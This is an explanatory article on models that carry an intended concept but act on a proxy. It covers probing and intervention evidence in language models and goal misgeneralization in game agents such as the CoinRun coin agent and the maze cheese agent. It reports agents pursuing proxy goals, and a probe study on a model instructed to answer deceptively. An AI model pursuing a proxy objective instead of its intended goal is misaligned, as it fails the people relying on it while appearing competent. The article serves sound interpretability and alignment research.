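# When a model holds the right concept but applies the wrong one

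## What it means to hold one concept and act on another

A finite set of training examples almost always fits more than one rule. Suppose that in a collection of labelled photographs, every camel stands on sand and every cow stands on grass. A classifier that tells the animals apart and one that tells sand from grass will give identical answers on the whole collection, so a perfect score doesn't show which of them training has produced. Testing the classifier on a photograph of a cow on a beach does show this. If it answers "camel", it may never have learned what a cow looks like. Alternatively, it may have learned the difference between cows and camels, in a form that the right tools could read from the network's internal state, but still based its answer on the sand. In the second case, the model holds the right concept and applies the wrong one.

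The *intended concept* is the distinction or goal that the trainer or user meant the model to act on, in this case the animal. The *applied concept* is the distinction or goal that predicts what the model does when the candidate concepts lead to different answers, in this case the ground. Sand is a *proxy* for camels because it coincides with them across the *training distribution* (the range of examples the model learned from, including their correlations) but may not do so later. The photographs in the collection are *ambiguous training data* because two or more concepts fit them equally well. The cow on the beach is a *disambiguating example* because the candidates lead to different answers for it. *Concept selection* is the process by which training or the prompt determines which of the fitting concepts the model acts on. The same failure can occur with goals as with categories, as when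 game agents keep heading for the place where the reward used to be.

Two other failures can produce the same wrong answer, and they need different fixes. A model may lack the concept altogether, so that nothing in its internal state distinguishes cows from camels. It then needs better inputs, more varied data or more capacity. Or a model may have the right aim but execute it badly. A classifier that judges by the animal will still get some blurred photographs wrong, and a game agent that aims for the coin can fall into a pit on the way. Execution errors cluster where the task is hard, whereas a misapplied concept causes errors wherever the proxy and the intended concept disagree, even in easy cases. More skill fixes poor execution, but it makes a model with the wrong aim more effective at pursuing that aim.

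This failure can take two forms, and the wrong answers look the same in both. The rest of the model may not use the intended concept at all, or it may use the concept but give more weight to something else.

### Training, activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. In training by gradient descent, a program compares the network's output with the correct label, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on outputs, so if two concepts yield the same outputs on every training example, the loss does not favour the one the trainer intended. Which concept the network uses then depends on other factors, such as which is easier to learn.

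The network computes its output through intermediate numbers called activations, often thousands at each layer. To find out whether the activations carry a concept, researchers freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it, record the activations and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from them. The probe is usually linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If it labels new inputs correctly, the concept is *decodable*.

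Being able to decode a concept from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They may delete the part of the activations that carries the concept, copy in activations from another input (*activation patching*), or add a chosen direction to the activations (*steering*).

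### A worked example with two features

The failure needs nothing more complicated than a model with two weights. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each example carries a background cue b = 3y and the intended feature f = y. Both give the label away perfectly, but the cue is three times as large. The model computes a score

s = w₁b + w₂f

and answers with the sign of s. Take the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), and start both weights at zero. A gradient step adds to (w₁, w₂) a positive multiple of (yb, yf), which equals (3y², y²), or simply (3, 1), because y² is always 1. Every example pushes in the same direction at every step, so the weights end up proportional to (3, 1). The overall scale does not affect the sign of the score, so set them to exactly 3 and 1. The score on the training data is then 9y + y = 10y, and every answer is right.

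If we flip the cue so that b = −3y while f still equals y, the score becomes −9y + y = −8y, and the model gets every answer wrong. A probe that puts all its weight on f still reads the correct label from these same examples with 100% accuracy.

Setting the cue to zero leaves a score of y, and the answers are right again. Setting the intended feature to zero changes the score from −8y to −9y, so the feature had been pushing the score toward the right answer, but the cue outweighed it. If w₂ had been zero, the feature would have been present but unused, and the model would have made the same mistakes. On the original training data, setting the intended feature to zero lowers the score from 10y to 9y and changes no answers, so someone who counted only right and wrong answers would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature.

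The model uses the cue because of its size. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how well it indicates the label, from its availability, roughly how easily a model picks it up. The two features above are equally predictive and differ only in availability. In experiments that varied the two properties independently, deep networks relied on available features more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and could favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. The two properties are hard to separate outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study centred on linear networks, found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label.

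Refitting the two weights repairs the model if the cue is uncorrelated with the label in the new data, with b = 3y in half of the examples and b = −3y in the other half. When the weights start from zero, the pushes on w₁ are +3 and −3 and cancel, while every push on w₂ is +1. The weights become proportional to (0, 1), so the model answers correctly whatever the background. Refitting does not change the features, which is why last-layer retraining can work on image classifiers.

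Training with only a few disambiguating examples helps much more slowly. If 5% of the examples have a flipped cue, the average initial push on w₁ is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, compared with 1 for w₂. After the first step, the score on a flipped example is proportional to −8.1y + y = −7.1y, hardly better than before. Long training eventually corrects this because the flipped examples come to account for most of the remaining loss.

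### The evidence a real case needs

The features in a real network are not labelled, so a claim that a model holds one concept and acts on another needs three kinds of evidence: a probe to show that the intended concept is present, test items for which the candidate concepts imply different answers, and an intervention to show which concept the model's answer depends on. Ideally, the failures can be told apart by their results, as follows.

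| Failure | Probe for the intended concept | Disambiguating examples | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | No better than its controls | Answers follow another concept, or chance | Nothing to remove |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | Answers follow another concept | Removing the intended concept changes nothing |
| Used but outweighed | Succeeds | Answers follow another concept | Removing the intended concept shifts the score; removing its rival restores right answers |
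| Right aim, poor execution | Usually succeeds | Errors follow difficulty | Removing the intended concept makes answers worse |

The probe and the model should be tested on the same items. Otherwise, a gap between their scores may only mean that one had an easier test. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robot arms, tested both on the same items. It fed recordings to Qwen3-4B, a small language model with public weights, and trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activations whether the robot had a fault. The probe was right on 83% of held-out items. When asked directly about the same items, the model was right 37% of the time, because it called every recording anomalous and only 38% of them were.

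Qwen3-4B had the information, but its answers did not reflect it. Always answering "anomalous" gives a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 50%, so the model was uninformative rather than worse than guessing, and a constant answer is hardly an applied concept. A probe trained on simple statistics of the raw signal scored 83%, and one trained on the activations of a network with random, untrained weights scored 84%. The fault was so plain in the input that almost any transformation of the signal would have preserved it, so Qwen3-4B carried the information without necessarily having learned anything about faults.

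In the same experiment, the model seems to have no learned representation of the type of fault. A linear probe identified the type, out of six possibilities, with an average accuracy of 45% over three runs, and a probe on the untrained network did equally well. Both beat the one in six expected by chance, but training had added nothing that a linear probe could find. The model's own answers were right 13% of the time. Better reporting might fix the model's answers about whether a fault exists, but it would not be enough to fix its answers about the type.

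*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) combines all three kinds of evidence on questions about cause and effect. In its disambiguating items, the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for instance by stipulating a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang fitted a linear probe only on items where evidence and common sense agree, froze it, and applied it to 80 disambiguating items. Across eight language models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no responses matched that answer between 35% and 53% of the time, and the gap did not close with size.

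Ding and Zhang describe the answers as reverting to common sense, but their figures support a weaker claim. A model that always followed common sense would score close to zero on such items, and one that always answered "no" would score 52.5%. The evidence clearly did not determine the answers, but it is less clear what did.

Their interventions on a seven-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. They measured how far the model's next-word probabilities differ between a question and its causally reversed twin. Deleting the directions that carry the causal answer shrank that difference by 96%, while deleting random directions left it almost unchanged, so the model does use this information when it compares the two questions. Yet pushing activations along the same directions did not reliably change any answers. Copying in the whole activation from a matched commonsense item did correct 57%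 of the items the model had got wrong, but the copy came from a layer near the very end of the network. It therefore included everything else the other prompt had produced there, including whatever was about to become its answer. The directions take part in the computation, but nobody has shown that the model answers wrongly because its final answer fails to draw on them.

The form in which the information is stored also matters. When Ding and Zhang applied the model's own output layer to the intermediate activations, it recovered the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, far below the probe. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found a similar gap in grammar, on sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader has to work out who is leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a trained probe identified the right person every time, while the model's behaviour and a readout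 through its own output layer were both 79% accurate. Part of any gap between the probe and the model's answers arises because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the task and the output layer is not.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

A probe is itself a trained model, and it can do well for reasons that have little to do with the network under study. The simplest is that the probe learns the task itself. If activations reveal which word the network is processing, a flexible enough probe can memorise a part of speech for each word, and its accuracy is then weak evidence that the network represents grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check, which assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags have no linguistic basis, so the probe can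 succeed only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability methods, still defines selectivity in the same way.

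The robot recordings show the limits of selectivity. The *FactoryBench* probe beat a version trained on shuffled labels by 34 points, but a probe on the untrained network did just as well. Comparing against shuffled labels rules out memorisation, but it can't show whether the network learned the concept or uses it.

Networks carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still predicted tense from the simplest of these models with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for the same model trained on ordinary pairs. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random initial vectors, the probe's accuracy on that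 architecture fell to about 60%. Even late in training, a high probe score is a poor guide to what the training objective depends on at that point. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small language models. The concepts usually became easier to decode as training continued, while the loss's sensitivity to the corresponding directions often peaked early and then fell.

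Removal experiments directly test whether a model uses the information it encodes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until none does better than guessing the most common class. It then measures how well the model still performs. In the language model BERT, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction.

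Deleting any directions may lower accuracy, so as a control Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy was still 89.7% after random deletion, so most of the damage from the original deletion was specific to grammar. For grammatical dependencies, the procedure had to delete 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and random deletion was almost as destructive. It left accuracy at 12.3%, compared with 7.1% for the targeted deletion.

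More recent experiments also distinguish between the information a model contains and the information it uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks trained on strings of balanced brackets, where the relevant structure is known exactly. Probes could still decode nesting depth and the distance between brackets on unfamiliar strings, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a chat model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's True or False answer. The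 two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Deleting shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Almost all the flips were from True to False, and they did not make the model more accurate, so the shared features influence the answer but do not simply control whether the model is honest.

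The probe may also have found the wrong concept, just as the model might. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this on an image classifier. They trained an ordinary probe for, say, horses, collected horse-free images that it wrongly flagged, and used those images as the examples of horses for a second probe, which was therefore trained without any real horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing, because they detected whatever tends to accompany the object.

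The two-feature example shows why better data on the concept alone would not prevent this. A probe trained for the intended feature on the original data, in which cue and feature agree, can separate the classes using only the feature, with a margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) of 1. Weights proportional to (3, 1) give a margin of √10, about 3.2, and training methods that favour wide margins will produce those weights. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves more generally that even when a concept's own features allow perfect accuracy, a maximum-margin probe gives weight to other features if these separate the examples nearest the boundary.

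This also undermines removal experiments, because if the probe's directions mix the concept with features that the model needs for its task, deleting them will damage the model whether or not it uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that by design could not rely on a given concept, then applied the removal procedure to them. On a task of spotting contradictions between sentences, where the concept was the presence of words such as "never", accuracy fell to chance at every correlation between concept and label that they tried except zero. Under the usual interpretation, that drop would have been wrongly taken as evidence that the classifier used the concept. Elazar and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. When they gave the damaged model the true part-of-speech labels and retrained its output stage, word prediction recovered. This shows that the labels are enough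 to make up the loss, but not that the removal deleted nothing else. Removal experiments are therefore most trustworthy when the concept is not correlated with the task label in the probe's data.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, November 2026) measured how much probes of equal accuracy can differ in this respect. Suppose a target concept T and a *nuisance* N, a different attribute that may correlate with T, are each 0 or 1. One score is T and another is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. The combined score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α when T = 0, so both scores rank every positive example above every negative one. They therefore have the same ranking accuracy, but only the combined score changes when N changes and T does not.

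Klein trained many linear probes on two chat models, using texts in which the target and nuisance agreed nine times out of ten, and then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. Sensitivity is the average shift in the probe's score divided by the gap between the two target classes, so 1 means the edit moved the score as far as changing the target would. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score more than half as far as changing the opinion of the service would. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the nuisance, equally accurate probes ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

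The probes' training data were the main cause. Reviewers write in the first person about equally often in negative and positive reviews, but Klein sampled the training texts so that first-person writing went with negative sentiment, and the probes learned that correlation. Training on texts where the target and nuisance concepts were uncorrelated brought the average shift to within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and on a set of product reviews. On the restaurant reviews, an average shift of up to 0.28 remained, and individual scores still moved by more than the average, apparently because the two opinions lie along similar directions in the model's activations.

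Where uncorrelated data are scarce, a few disambiguating examples can at least help choose a probe. Selecting probes by their accuracy on reviews where food and service disagree, instead of by overall accuracy, lowered average sensitivity on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.69 to 0.54. When the selection also included probes from which Klein had first deleted the nuisance direction, average sensitivity fell to 0.34, while ranking accuracy dropped by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

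## Game agents that go where the reward used to be

Reinforcement learning trains a network, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions in an environment such as a video game, some outcomes earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the choices that led to reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what is on the screen. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills outside the training distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. It then scores badly, even if the reward correctly specified what the designers wanted. This differs from the problem of rewarding the wrong thing, where an agent can score well without doing what the designers wanted.

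Games are convenient for studying this because a researcher can move the reward without changing the rest of the game and watch where the agent goes. Two well-studied agents, one trained to collect a coin and one to find cheese in a maze, both tend to go to where the reward used to be. Researchers found a representation of the cheese's location in the maze agent's network and changed the agent's route by editing that representation. The coin agent's network may not represent the coin.

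### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and jumps over obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, varied enough that memorising a series of moves would not help. But they put the coin against a wall at the far right of every level, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin". They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

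This behaviour fits the rule "go right", but the agents might instead have been heading for the tall wall that the coin had always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The wall did affect another part of the network. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains two outputs on top of the same image-processing layers. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm uses that estimate to evaluate the actor's moves. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the actor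 kept going. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so even a critic with the right values might not produce an actor with the right goal.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. The two-weight model described earlier responded slowly to a small share of flipped examples, but long training eventually corrected it, and these agents also trained for a long time, 200 million steps. In a replication by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

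### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A low test score does not by itself show a wrong goal, because an agent may simply fall apart in unfamiliar levels. The definition that Langosco and colleagues propose compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is a prior weight. The first sum is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal. The second is the path's probability if the agent is a *device*, a fixed rule that maps observations to moves without pursuing a goal. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

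Langosco and colleagues computed both sums on a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million (e^15.9) times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route was about 20 (e^3) times more probable under the mechanical one. However, they built each path to fit one of the explanations instead of taking it from a trained agent, and the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

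For real games, a cruder check is to score the agent on the proxy as well as on the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one went out of their way to gather every key when the ratio was reversed, although half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the same game to study training methods and counted the keys the agent was carrying. Levels that distinguished the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests over-collecting. The counts indicated that low-scoring agents still had the skill to pursue the proxy.

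### Does the CoinRun agent represent the coin?

An agent might run past the coin because its network does not register the coin, because it registers the coin without using it, or because it gives moving right more weight. Langosco and colleagues' results offer only hints about which explanation is right. The critic's estimate responded little to the coin, which suggests that the network does not register the coin or does not use it. But the agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not detect coins would. Maps of the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate also occasionally highlighted the coin, though they highlighted the end wall at least as strongly.

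In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. They trained a standard agent with the coin at the right end of the level, and an expert agent with coins at random positions. Whenever the standard agent asked for help, the expert supplied the move. They first had the agent ask when the probabilities it gave to its possible moves showed that it was uncertain. Across 1,000 test levels, the agent collected more coins this way than without help, but it rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Using a detector of unusual internal states to decide when to ask worked about as well as asking at random, and these requests showed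 no correlation with the coin's appearance.

To measure how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, the helper chose either the standard agent's move or the expert's. A helper that saw the raw image chose the expert's move in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% with it absent. A helper that saw only the standard agent's internal state, taken from its second-to-last layer, chose the expert's move in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second helper tended to choose the expert's move near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

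This is indirect evidence from one training setup, PPO on CoinRun. A helper learns whatever raises the score, which may not include everything it could read from the activations. The helper that read the internal state far outperformed asking at random, and even outperformed the expert playing alone, so it had little to gain from detecting the coin even if the information was there. Its two rates differ, but that could reflect either some trace of the coin or only where coins and ledges occur. A more direct test would train probes for the coin's presence at several depths, with an untrained network as a control. Earlier layers are worth testing because the second-to-last layer comes just before the choice of move, and by then a network may have dropped information it held halfway through.

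### The maze agent and its cheese channels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to control a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then trained separate networks with the cheese at a random spot in a larger top-right region. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The maze required a wider range of positions than CoinRun, where a narrow range was enough.

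In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it often continued toward the corner, and in some it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

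The network processes the screen as a stack of grids called channels. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and each position in a grid corresponds to a patch of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and picked out eleven channels whose high activations moved with it. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze, and repeated this across 200 mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, though not only, through the cheese's location.

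The contrast was smaller when averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese channels' activations came from mazes with the cheese in a random location, and by 0.88% when the location matched. For eleven channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese channels were sensitive to where the cheese was. The agent has no real choice at most squares in a maze, which may be why the effect is much clearer at forks.

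Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one position in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This control is only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores cheese, and targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Mini and colleagues measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of making the correct move at each step of the direct route. With the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Because these are probabilities per step, a score of 0.647 means about a 1.3% chance of making ten correct moves in a row, although the agent may also arrive after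 a pause or a detour, which the measure leaves out. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways that these channels do not capture.

The maze agent uses the intended concept, but other influences sometimes outweigh it. It probably differs from the CoinRun agent because of the training levels. An agent that always goes right will collect every coin in CoinRun's training levels, so it gains nothing by detecting the coin. A maze agent that goes to the 5-by-5 region still has to find the cheese inside it. Mini and colleagues' data on other networks fit this explanation. Networks trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region, while those trained with larger regions did. Searching the 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 networks for cheese channels would further test the explanation.

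### Does channel 55 hold a goal or a belief?

The team had presented its results earlier in 2023 in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and readers disputed what the channels represent. One asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a target that tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing where the agent believes the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. The team also argued that the channels do more than record a position, because several of them encode the cheese's location but seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions.

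The reader accepted that any motivation must consist of simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs about the world may not change its behaviour in a predictable way. Editing its values might work better, if they exist as a separate part of the network. The team agreed that such redirection was unlikely to be practical for very advanced systems, and said it was mainly interested in how training forms goals.

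The two interpretations are hard to separate in this agent because it only ever learned to approach cheese. They would be easier to separate in an agent that approaches cheese in some situations and avoids it in others. Editing that agent's belief about the cheese's location would change where it went in both situations, while editing its goal would change whether it approached or avoided the same spot.

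Another experiment by Mini and colleagues fits the belief interpretation better. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector often made the agent behave as if they had hidden the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese, although a stronger motivation presumably would have. Under either interpretation, the network represents the cheese's location, and the agent's actions depend on that representation.

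### One goal or several

In the same discussion, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, concluded that the maze agent had learned several goals and that the situation determines which is active. He was responding to the idea that training selects the policy that earns the most reward, with the network's built-in tendencies only breaking ties, which is how people often describe it. If the cheese is always in one square, going to that square and going to the cheese earn the same reward. This is no longer true when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, because an agent can reach the region without reaching the cheese. Strict selection for reward should therefore have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, but the trained agent sometimes went elsewhere. Turner's conclusion is a central claim of *shard theory*, which explains an agent's behaviour by many context-dependent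 drives that form in the situations where it received reward.

Mini and colleagues found some support for this when they predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances. These were the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both along the path and in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. Context clearly matters, but these distances leave much of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Across thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, the agent was less likely to pursue the cheese when it was farther from the corner or farther along the path. In four of them, the straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite effect, so it is less certain that just seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent.

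Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the view Turner was attacking because, taken literally, it would imply that networks memorise their training data. Turner's argument also depends on how goals are counted. "Go toward the top right until the cheese is near, then go to the cheese" can be counted as a single rule, and an agent following it could earn full reward in training. Turner would call it two goals with a switch between them, but on either description the agent's behaviour can't be explained by a single destination.

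Later in the network, the cheese and the corner appear to affect which way the agent moves through some of the same channels. In the last convolutional layer, high activity in one channel means "go right". When the cheese is in the training region, going right almost always leads toward it. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active at a fork, the agent still went right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way in only 33% of the mazes and the corner in the other 67%. Setting a similar "go up" channel to zero raised the agent's success from 40% to 52% on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but going up is seldom useful in those mazes, so discouraging it could help whether or not the agent has a goal of reaching the corner.

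### How an agent with several goals chooses a target

A follow-up to the maze work used Heist, a game where the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. When the experimenters removed the locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of runs. It had learned the key order required in training as a proxy for reaching the gem.

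This network used the same channels for every key and for the gem, but at different overall activation levels. Negative activations marked parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected the objects there. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer, which mimics a later stage of the game, made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in only 52%. Such shifts can push activations outside their normal range, so they may not reproduce how the agent ordinarily chooses. Setting activations to zero in chosen regions stays within that range and reliably kept the agent out of those regions. The results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

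Probes on the same network are also relevant to whether the CoinRun agent represents the coin. They identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, 76.8% in the second-to-last layer and about 20%, no better than chance, in the last. If the CoinRun network is similar, reading its second-to-last layer should still have revealed something about the coin.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found, in much simpler mazes, that training history also affects which target an agent prefers. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The agents' choices were largely predictable, even though training had not taught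 them how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

These consistent rankings are compatible with Turner's view, because each choice rate is an average over 100 mazes, and the distances that influenced the cheese agent vary between mazes.

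Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second object did not have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore considerably change the final preferences. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few variables. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including for kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to.

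Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had both fitted the training data perfectly, and there seems to be no general rule about which one an agent will act on.

### Repair by concept extrapolation

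More varied training levels prevent the failure, but the designers have to know in advance what to vary. *Concept extrapolation* is an attempt to extend an agent's goal to new situations after training. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a proprietary algorithm for this on the game of the same name. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and saved images of what it saw. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

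Armstrong and colleagues used these candidates in two agents. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidates. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the image that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The baseline was a scripted agent that just moved right and sometimes jumped. The percentages measure how often each agent got the coin when it lay in a random place.

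| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the scripted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| With the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues report a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares their agent's margin over the scripted agent, 16.20 points, with the standard agent's margin, 3.63 points. The share of levels in which the agent got the coin rose by about a fifth, from 59.13% to 71.70%. The scripted agent is still a useful comparison because it shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Without it, the standard agent's 59.13% might look like evidence that it usually aims for the coin.

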